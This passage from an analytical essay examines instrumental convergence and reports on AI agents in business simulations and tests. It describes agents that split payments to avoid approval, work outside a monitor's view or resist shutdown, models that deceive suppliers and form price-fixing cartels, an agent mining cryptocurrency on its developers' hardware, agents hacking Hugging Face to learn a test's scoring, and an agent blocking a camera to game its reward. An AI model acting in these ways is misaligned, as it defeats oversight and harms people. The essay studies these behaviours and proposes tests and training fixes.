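| Easy to please: happy with every outcome but one | Gets what it wants for certain | Gets what it wants 5 times in 6 |
| Hard to please: happy with only one outcome | Gets what it wants 1 time in 3 | Gets what it wants 1 time in 2 |

The two agents want different kinds of power. The agent with the report will be satisfied with almost any way the week could go, as long as the translation arrives.

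Tarsney thinks his positive results matter most for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, or the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they can already expect a very good result without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it. An agent that already has $100 and is 99 per cent sure of success has much less reason to seek it than one that wants as many reports as possible. Tarsney adds that in a world with many competing powers, we might be able to predict relatively little about what AI systems will do from the usefulness of power.

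His argument doesn't rest on money pumps. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and says he is sceptical of the argument that sure losses would make agents do so. He leaves aside agents that dislike seeking power, and thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's aims, we should consider it no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. That seems right for random aims, but developers choose what they train for, so their systems' aims aren't random.

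Thorstad objects to the way some of these results count states. In the 2021 result about rankings of final states, staying on was favoured because it led to three states, while switching off led to only one. Suppose we replace the single off state with a large set of harmless states, in which the agent counts different numbers of sheep, and let the agent move freely between them. Counting states would now favour switching off. A sensible agent would presumably see that these states are much alike, but then the number of states was never a good guide to what it would do.

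Other philosophers are divided. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that such arguments need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that neither of the two kinds of account it examines supports a dangerous version of instrumental convergence. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still hold that instrumental convergence suggests AI systems will seek power and self-preservation.

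### Waiting for approval, being monitored and being shut down

Human oversight uses up an AI system's time and compute, because people make it wait for approval, check its work and sometimes switch it off. Whether an efficient agent avoids these losses depends on how it ranks the outcomes that include them.

Suppose the owner wants to approve any payment above $25, approval takes three hours, and the agent treats each hour as worth $5. It has three ways to pay the $40:

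| Plan | Money | Waiting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, wait, then pay | $40 | $15 | $55 |
| Pay without asking | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| Make two payments of $20, which need no approval | $40 | $0 | $40 |

If approval is only a cost, the agent doesn't ask for it. The owner could fine the agent for skipping approval, but with a $10 fine, skipping would still be cheaper than waiting. If the agent expects the owner to notice only one time in ten, the fine has to be more than $150 to deter it.

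If approval is a side constraint, paying without asking isn't among the plans the agent compares. Waiting still costs $15, so the constraint has a shadow price, but the agent can't pay to remove it. It will still choose the cheapest remaining plan, which is to split the payment. To prevent this, the owner has to reword the constraint, for example to require approval for the whole task before the agent spends any money. Then only the first plan is left.

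The owner could also make approval part of the task, so that an unapproved translation doesn't count as finished. The agent would then wait willingly, but it might mislead the owner to get approval unless it also had a rule against that.

If a monitor that rereads every step doubles the compute a task needs, an agent that prefers to use less compute also has a reason to work where the monitor can't see it. An agent with a constraint against avoiding the monitor has to save compute in other ways. Some of these help the owner too, such as asking all its questions in the morning and working on something else while it waits for the answers.

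Whether an agent counts gross or net spending also affects what it loses by being shut down. An agent that counts gross spending loses the report if its owner switches it off before the report is finished, and nothing if the owner does so afterwards. An agent that counts net spending could always have earned more, so it loses something whenever it is switched off. A constraint against interfering with shutdown would rule out plans to prevent it for both agents. Without that constraint, even the agent with a single report might try to stay on until the translation arrives. But wanting to stay on isn't the same as wanting to take control, and Thorstad criticises arguments that move from one to the other without further support.

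### Resisting a change of aims

Omohundro argued that an AI system would also have an incentive to preserve its goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares explain this with the example of a system that wants paperclips. It expects there to be fewer paperclips if somebody changes its goals, so it has a reason to prevent the change. On this view, a change of goals is a loss according to the agent's current preferences.

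Suppose the owner decides on Monday that the agent should process invoices instead of getting the report translated. The agent still has its $100, so careful budgeting gives it no reason to object. But it would not get the translation, and this is the same kind of loss as the professor's broken promises, which the first premise overlooked. Once the translation has arrived, the agent loses nothing by the change, so a bounded aim gives it a reason to resist only until it has met that aim.

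Gallow thinks preserving desires is the most plausible of the means that people have said most agents would pursue. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change her desires so that she will choose the first prize. Because she may also care whether her desires change, there are three possible results: she keeps them and gets the first prize, keeps them and gets the second, or changes them and gets the first. If how much she likes each result is random, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

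Suppose Sia wants only to press the left button as often as possible. If pressing the right button would make her want to press only the right one, she has a reason to avoid it. But Gallow describes an exception, in which each button makes her want only to press the other one. She then wants to press the left button even though doing so changes her desires.

Rhyss's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), a post about a paper written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Once it gives up the goal, it no longer has a goal that it is failing to pursue. So an agent that drops the report on Monday and does nothing about it on Tuesday hasn't been irrational on either day.

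One might reply that on Monday, while the agent still wants the report, it can foresee that dropping the aim will mean no report, so it will keep the aim if it chooses whatever it expects to lead to the report. This is a good reply for an agent whose aims on Monday are about what will exist on Friday. It doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about what it is doing now, such as the agent that refuses to tell this lie and has no view about lies it might tell tomorrow. The timing argument is about what rationality requires, so it also doesn't rule out that training will produce systems that protect their aims.

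### How a means becomes a final aim

So far the agent has wanted money only for the report. People often start that way and end up wanting money for itself. John Stuart Mill observed in *Utilitarianism* that money is worth only what it can buy, yet many people want to have it more than they want to use it. The psychologist Gordon Allport used the term functional autonomy for motives that outlast the needs that first produced them. One of his examples was a miser who keeps adding to a hoard he has no use for.

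Something similar has happened in a simple AI system. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also developed the goal of collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad doubts that a system trained on most areas of human knowledge would do this. When he suggested hoarding keys to the language model GPT-4o, it replied that this would be counterproductive. The reply is weak evidence for his view, since a system could say that hoarding is counterproductive and still hoard.

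The same could happen to the agent with the report. Suppose its developers train it on thousands of tasks, and it does better on nearly all of them when it has more money left. The training would reward both an agent that wants money for its tasks and one that wants money for its own sake, and might not distinguish between them. If the agent came to want money for its own sake, it would take the side job even if it counted gross spending and had already finished the report. Its aim would no longer be bounded, so the fourth premise wouldn't cover it. A money pump wouldn't correct this, because an agent that wants as much money as possible can have consistent preferences.

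## What AI agents trained for results have done with money, time and compute

The agent that hoarded keys got its new aim from training, with no exploiter involved. A 2026 dispute about money pumps reached the same point in the comments under *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the post in which Shah described the twitching robot.

### The dispute under Shah's post

One commenter thought Shah had missed how the argument works in practice, because almost any training that grades later results will penalize strategies that go in circles. Natural selection does the same to animals, which is why they mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. An AI could strongly prefer histories full of circular trades, but the commenter thought training would remove that preference. As evidence, the commenter cited the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI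 models and data, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. The commenter thought that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too muddled to do this.

The commenter is right that training can discourage going in circles. The training at issue, reinforcement learning, makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Suppose a driving program earns one point for reaching Palo Alto, and each step on the way cuts the point's value by 1 per cent. Arriving in ten steps earns 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Adding a six-step loop reduces this to 0.99¹⁶, or about 0.85, so training makes such loops rarer even though nobody is exploiting the program. But if the designers instead gave a point for every lap of the bay, the same training would produce a program that drove round it for ever.

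A reply to the commenter divided the argument into two parts:

1. Outcomes are what matters to the agent, for some reason that the argument has to supply.
2. If outcomes are what matters to an agent, a highly competent one will seek things like power and resources.

On this account, Shah showed only that the first part is necessary. Someone who wanted to ignore all planning and act at random could satisfy that desire perfectly without endangering anyone. Training that grades results is a legitimate way to supply the first part. The reply's author agreed that developers increasingly train AI this way, and strongly expects by default that powerful AI systems will care almost exclusively about outcomes. But nobody has proved that they must, and the author thinks this gap is important for anyone trying to build safe systems.

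Other commenters disagreed about what "coherent" means. If it means being effective at bringing about future outcomes, a coherent agent pursues outcomes by definition. If it means skilfully satisfying one's own preferences, an agent can be perfectly coherent without caring about outcomes.

Shah added that in a world without chance, the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions require little more than transitivity, so it would be strange if someone could show from them alone that an AI was dangerous. He has become more inclined to expect powerful AI systems to pursue goals, because he now thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce such systems. It is still unclear to him whether this training leads to goals.

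The exchange shows that, as a matter of logic, sure losses don't make an agent care about outcomes. The commenter who defended the money pump relied on training to do that. The exchange leaves open which outcomes training makes an agent care about, over how long a period, and whether the agent still follows any rules after training.

Whether the laboratory's purchasing system learns to keep its university contract depends on how training scores it. The system would use $200 of its budget if it kept the contract and $120 if it broke the contract by reselling. If training scores it only on money used, it learns to resell. Suppose the trainers also deduct $100 for each breach they spot. If they spot every breach, reselling costs the equivalent of $220, and the system learns to keep the contract. If they spot half, reselling costs the equivalent of $170 on average, and the system learns to resell.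 Training removes waste in all three cases, including the two in which the system learns to break the contract.

Results are also often easier to score than conduct. A trading firm knows its profit every evening, while a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

### How to tell thrift from other aims

An agent that uses little of a resource, or collects a lot of it, could have several different aims. To help tell them apart, we can look at what the agent does once more of the resource would no longer help with its task. We can also look at what it does when a rule forbids the method that uses the least of the resource and the agent has reason to think nobody is checking.

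| Agent | Once it has enough for the task | When a rule blocks the cheapest way |
|---|---|---|
| Thrifty, with the rule as a side constraint | Stops collecting | Pays more |
| Thrifty, with the rule as a cost | Stops collecting | Breaks the rule if the saving is larger than the likely penalty |
| Wants money as a means to an open-ended aim | Never has enough, but drops money if something else serves the aim better | Depends on whether it has side constraints |
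| Wants money for its own sake | Goes on collecting, even after the task is over | Depends on whether it has side constraints |

The first observation shows what the money is for and the second shows how the agent treats rules, so knowing one doesn't tell us the other. An honest miser, for example, would pay more to avoid breaking a contract and still go on saving forever.

The first observation is easy to misread because an agent that isn't sure it has enough may keep collecting as a reserve. The experimenter should therefore give it far more than it could need. An agent may also collect out of habit. The key-collecting agent had learned to pick up keys, but to find out whether it would look for new ways to reach them, someone would have had to put them behind a new kind of obstacle. An agent that finds new ways to get money after the old way stops working is more likely to want money than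 one that repeats the old moves.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed. Some models misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and some went off on tangents from which they rarely recovered. They wasted money because they lost track of the business, so making their preferences consistent would not have helped much.

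The current version starts with $500 and lasts one simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds suppliers who act against the model's interests. The score is the final bank balance. A model that wasted nothing but did no business would finish with $500 minus the fees. On Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,515, or 31 times its starting money. The simulation therefore measures how well a model acquires resources more than how well it avoids waste. Petersson saw this as part of its purpose, since many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require a system that can acquire capital.

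Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs for each of the three models and four arena games, in which the models ran vending machines at the same location. The models did not collude with each other, but all three deceived their suppliers.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena | Conduct towards suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
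| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Hid duplicate shipments, as a written policy |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Made up price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms |

Much of this is simple thrift, getting the same goods for less. If a model invents a price history to get a can of drink for 90 cents instead of $1.00, it saves ten cents, the same amount it would save by bargaining honestly to that price. An agent can therefore become dishonest just by getting better at saving money, without wanting more than it was given, unless it has a rule against lying that it won't trade for savings.

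### Price-fixing

In the arena tests of July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran neighbouring vending machines on a busy street in a simulated San Francisco. They could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the models knew they were writing to other AI systems but not which ones.

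GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a bottle of water that cost $1.50 for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 matched the lower price. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the agreement first, then complained to the simulated management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or thrown out. The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.

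The price cut makes sense for an agent that counts only money. Suppose each of the three models would sell 100 bottles a week at $2.15, making 65 cents a bottle, or $65. If one charges a cent less and gets all 300 sales, it makes $192. Its rivals can match the price within a day, so the gain doesn't last. An agent that treated its promise as a side constraint would not have made this calculation.

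Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six runs. It broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also began selling goods wholesale, offered rivals discounts only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused.

Price fixing is resource acquisition rather than thrift, because it brings in more money from customers and doesn't reduce what a model spends. Opus 5's plan to install a second machine, when its assignment was to run one, is also resource acquisition. The plan is the closest the tests come to the second observation in the table, with the assignment as the rule, but it is weak evidence. Inc. Russia reports the plan without mentioning a finished installation, and a model might read "you run one machine" as a description of its starting point rather than a limit.

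Opus 5 also behaved differently towards customers and suppliers. In its solo runs, it never lied to a customer directly, but it deliberately ignored requests for refunds it owed. It told suppliers about cheaper competing offers that didn't exist. If it had a rule against lying, the rule covered only customers and allowed silence. An agent looking for the cheapest plan its rules permit would find a gap like that.

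None of this shows that the models want money for its own sake. The score is in dollars, so another dollar always helps, and the experiment can't show whether a model would stop seeking money once it had enough. To test this, the experimenters could promise full marks for any balance above $5,000, tell each model when it had passed that figure with a month's costs to spare, and leave it to run the machine until the end of the year. A model with a bounded aim would keep the machine stocked and answer its customers. One that kept arranging cartels would be either valuing money beyond what its task required or repeating a habit. The experimenters could then explicitly ban price-fixing and see whether the model tried to get the same result through wholesale discounts.

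### How much of this is the score

The models have behaved differently from one release to the next, although their goal in the simulation is still to make as much money as possible. In February 2026, according to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and, months later in the simulation, denied having done so.

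Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, from May, reports that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Those three models had also lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, which Opus 4.8 did not do. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, reports that the earlier behaviour returned in Claude Fable 5, which planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's supplies. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

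Opus 4.8 and the three September models were told to maximise a balance, as Fable 5 was, but they formed cartels less readily. The difference presumably comes from how developers trained each model before the simulation, rather than from the instruction. The comparison is rough, because the models also faced different rivals.

The releases don't show that honest conduct costs money either. Opus 4.8 earned less than Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs suspects another cause. On its highest setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its working memory more often and had to summarize its past more than twice as often. On a lower setting it earned more, though still less than Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Sol formed no cartels and earned the most of the three September models, both alone and in the arena, though it cheated its suppliers.

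Andon Labs' researchers acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers see the simulation as a source of individual observations, not as grounds for ranking models by trustworthiness. People who are ruthless in a board game don't usually behave that way outside it. Petersson answers that people generally know the difference between a game and real life, and that nobody has shown that AI models do.

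A later run shows how such knowledge can distort a test. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the simulation and remembered details from the paper about it, such as that each product had its own price sensitivity. The model suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt and thought customer complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and customers who ask for refunds.

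The model came twelfth. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Its suspicion made it wasteful, and also means that good conduct in such a test could come from a rule the model follows everywhere or from a guess about what examiners want to see. An experimenter who wants to know how an agent treats rules when nobody is checking has to make it believe that nobody is, and this gets harder as models read more about the tests.

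An agent running a real shop can have the opposite fault. In Project Vend, Anthropic told a model to make a profit, but it gave away stock.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer by writing and running code. Its developers reported that during training it used some of their hardware to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing calculations that earn digital money. They said nobody had instructed it to do this, and they regarded the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

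The mining wasted the developers' hardware, which was meant for training. It would count as acquiring resources for the agent, but its purpose is unclear, because an agent learning to complete computing tasks may have nothing to spend money on. The agent might have been pursuing money for its own sake or as a step in some larger plan. The mining might also have been one of the many pointless things that agents try during reinforcement learning, perhaps because the agent had read so much text about mining.

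The developers' records could help decide between these. If mining became more common as training went on, something was rewarding it. If the agent never did anything with the proceeds, it probably wasn't using them as a means. It would also help to know whether the agent mined when its task needed the same hardware. An agent that wanted a good score, unlike one that wanted money, would stop mining as soon as it slowed the task down.

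An older comment under Shah's post explains how a program could take resources without having any goal involving them. A chess program might use so much memory that the computer closes other programs to keep running. This frees memory, so the chess program can examine more positions and win more games, and training then strengthens whatever style of play uses up memory early. The program never learns that other programs exist, yet an observer might conclude that it was removing its rivals. One test would be to move it to a machine with plenty of memory, where it would go on using memory in the same way even though this no longer helped it win.

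### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of their behaviour and reasoning the following month. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

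METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to get the answers.

The agents gained access, which is a tradeable resource, and apparently wanted it as a way to get information about the scoring. The attack didn't conserve resources, because hundreds of agents spent time and compute on a target outside their task. The finding is consistent with several final aims. An agent that wants a high score could use knowledge of how the scorer works, and so could an agent that wants to do the task as the testers intended but isn't sure what they will count. Stealing the answers would have fitted the first aim much better than the second.

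The agents' conduct supports the commenter's claim that these systems can pursue a distant result together without repeatedly returning to where they started. It doesn't support the further inference from avoiding sure losses to wanting outcomes. The published findings don't report anyone money-pumping the agents, and a group of agents that each followed a rule against entering other people's systems could have coordinated equally well on something harmless.

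Two changes to the test would help narrow down what the agents were aiming for. The testers could offer an approved but slow way to ask how scoring works. Agents that were only uncertain about the task would have a good reason to use it. Agents that still used the unapproved route to save time would be treating the boundary of the test as something to trade off against time. The testers could also announce that they had recorded the final scores and that nothing could change them. If the agents believed this and kept attacking, they must have been pursuing something other than the score, perhaps the information itself.

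### Rewarding approved steps

If grading later results teaches agents to care about results, developers could grade something else. MONA, a 2025 training method from a team of researchers that included Shah, does this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. At step t, the agent learns to maximise

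r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With MONA, it learns to maximise

r_t + a_t,

where a_t is an overseer's rating of the action. The overseer may think as far ahead as it likes when it rates the action, but the agent gets no credit for later rewards. It therefore has no training incentive to take a step now that will let it cheat the scoring later.

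In the purchasing example, the system cheats in two steps, first buying 100 more hours than it needs and then reselling them. Ordinary training on the final budget would reinforce the purchase because it leads to an $80 saving. Under MONA, the purchase gets credit only if the overseer approves of it, and an overseer who knows that the task needs 100 hours will probably ask what the other 100 are for. MONA doesn't protect against cheating in a single step. If the system already had spare hours and the trainers rewarded it for the money from selling them, it would learn to sell them unless the overseer's penalty for the sale outweighed that reward.

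The researchers tested MONA on several simple tasks, including one in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers wanted one box in the hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent scored a point for each box. An agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block the camera with a box and push in more. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as the designers wanted. Its measured performance was lower only because the other agent had scored extra points by cheating.

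The loss may be more serious where the extra score is legitimate. Suppose the purchasing system finds that ordering from a new supplier in January will qualify it for a discount in June that its overseer has never heard of. Ordinary training would reward the January order for the June saving. Under MONA, the order gets a low rating because it looks slightly worse to the overseer than the usual one. An agent trained this way can find good plans only as far as its overseer can recognise the first steps, which is a drawback for developers who hope that AI systems will find plans nobody else would think of.

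One could also train an agent on results first, then train a second to copy it except where the first breaks the rules, as the copying trader did. This takes roughly two rounds of training instead of one, and the first agent might do damage before the second is ready.

Vending-Bench would be a good place to measure how much less a model earns on a longer task when it is trained for approval instead of results. One copy of a model could learn from its final balance, and another from an overseer's ratings of each order, email and price change. Both would then run the machine for a simulated year. The difference between their balances would measure the lost earnings, and the second copy's emails to suppliers would show what it had given up for approval.
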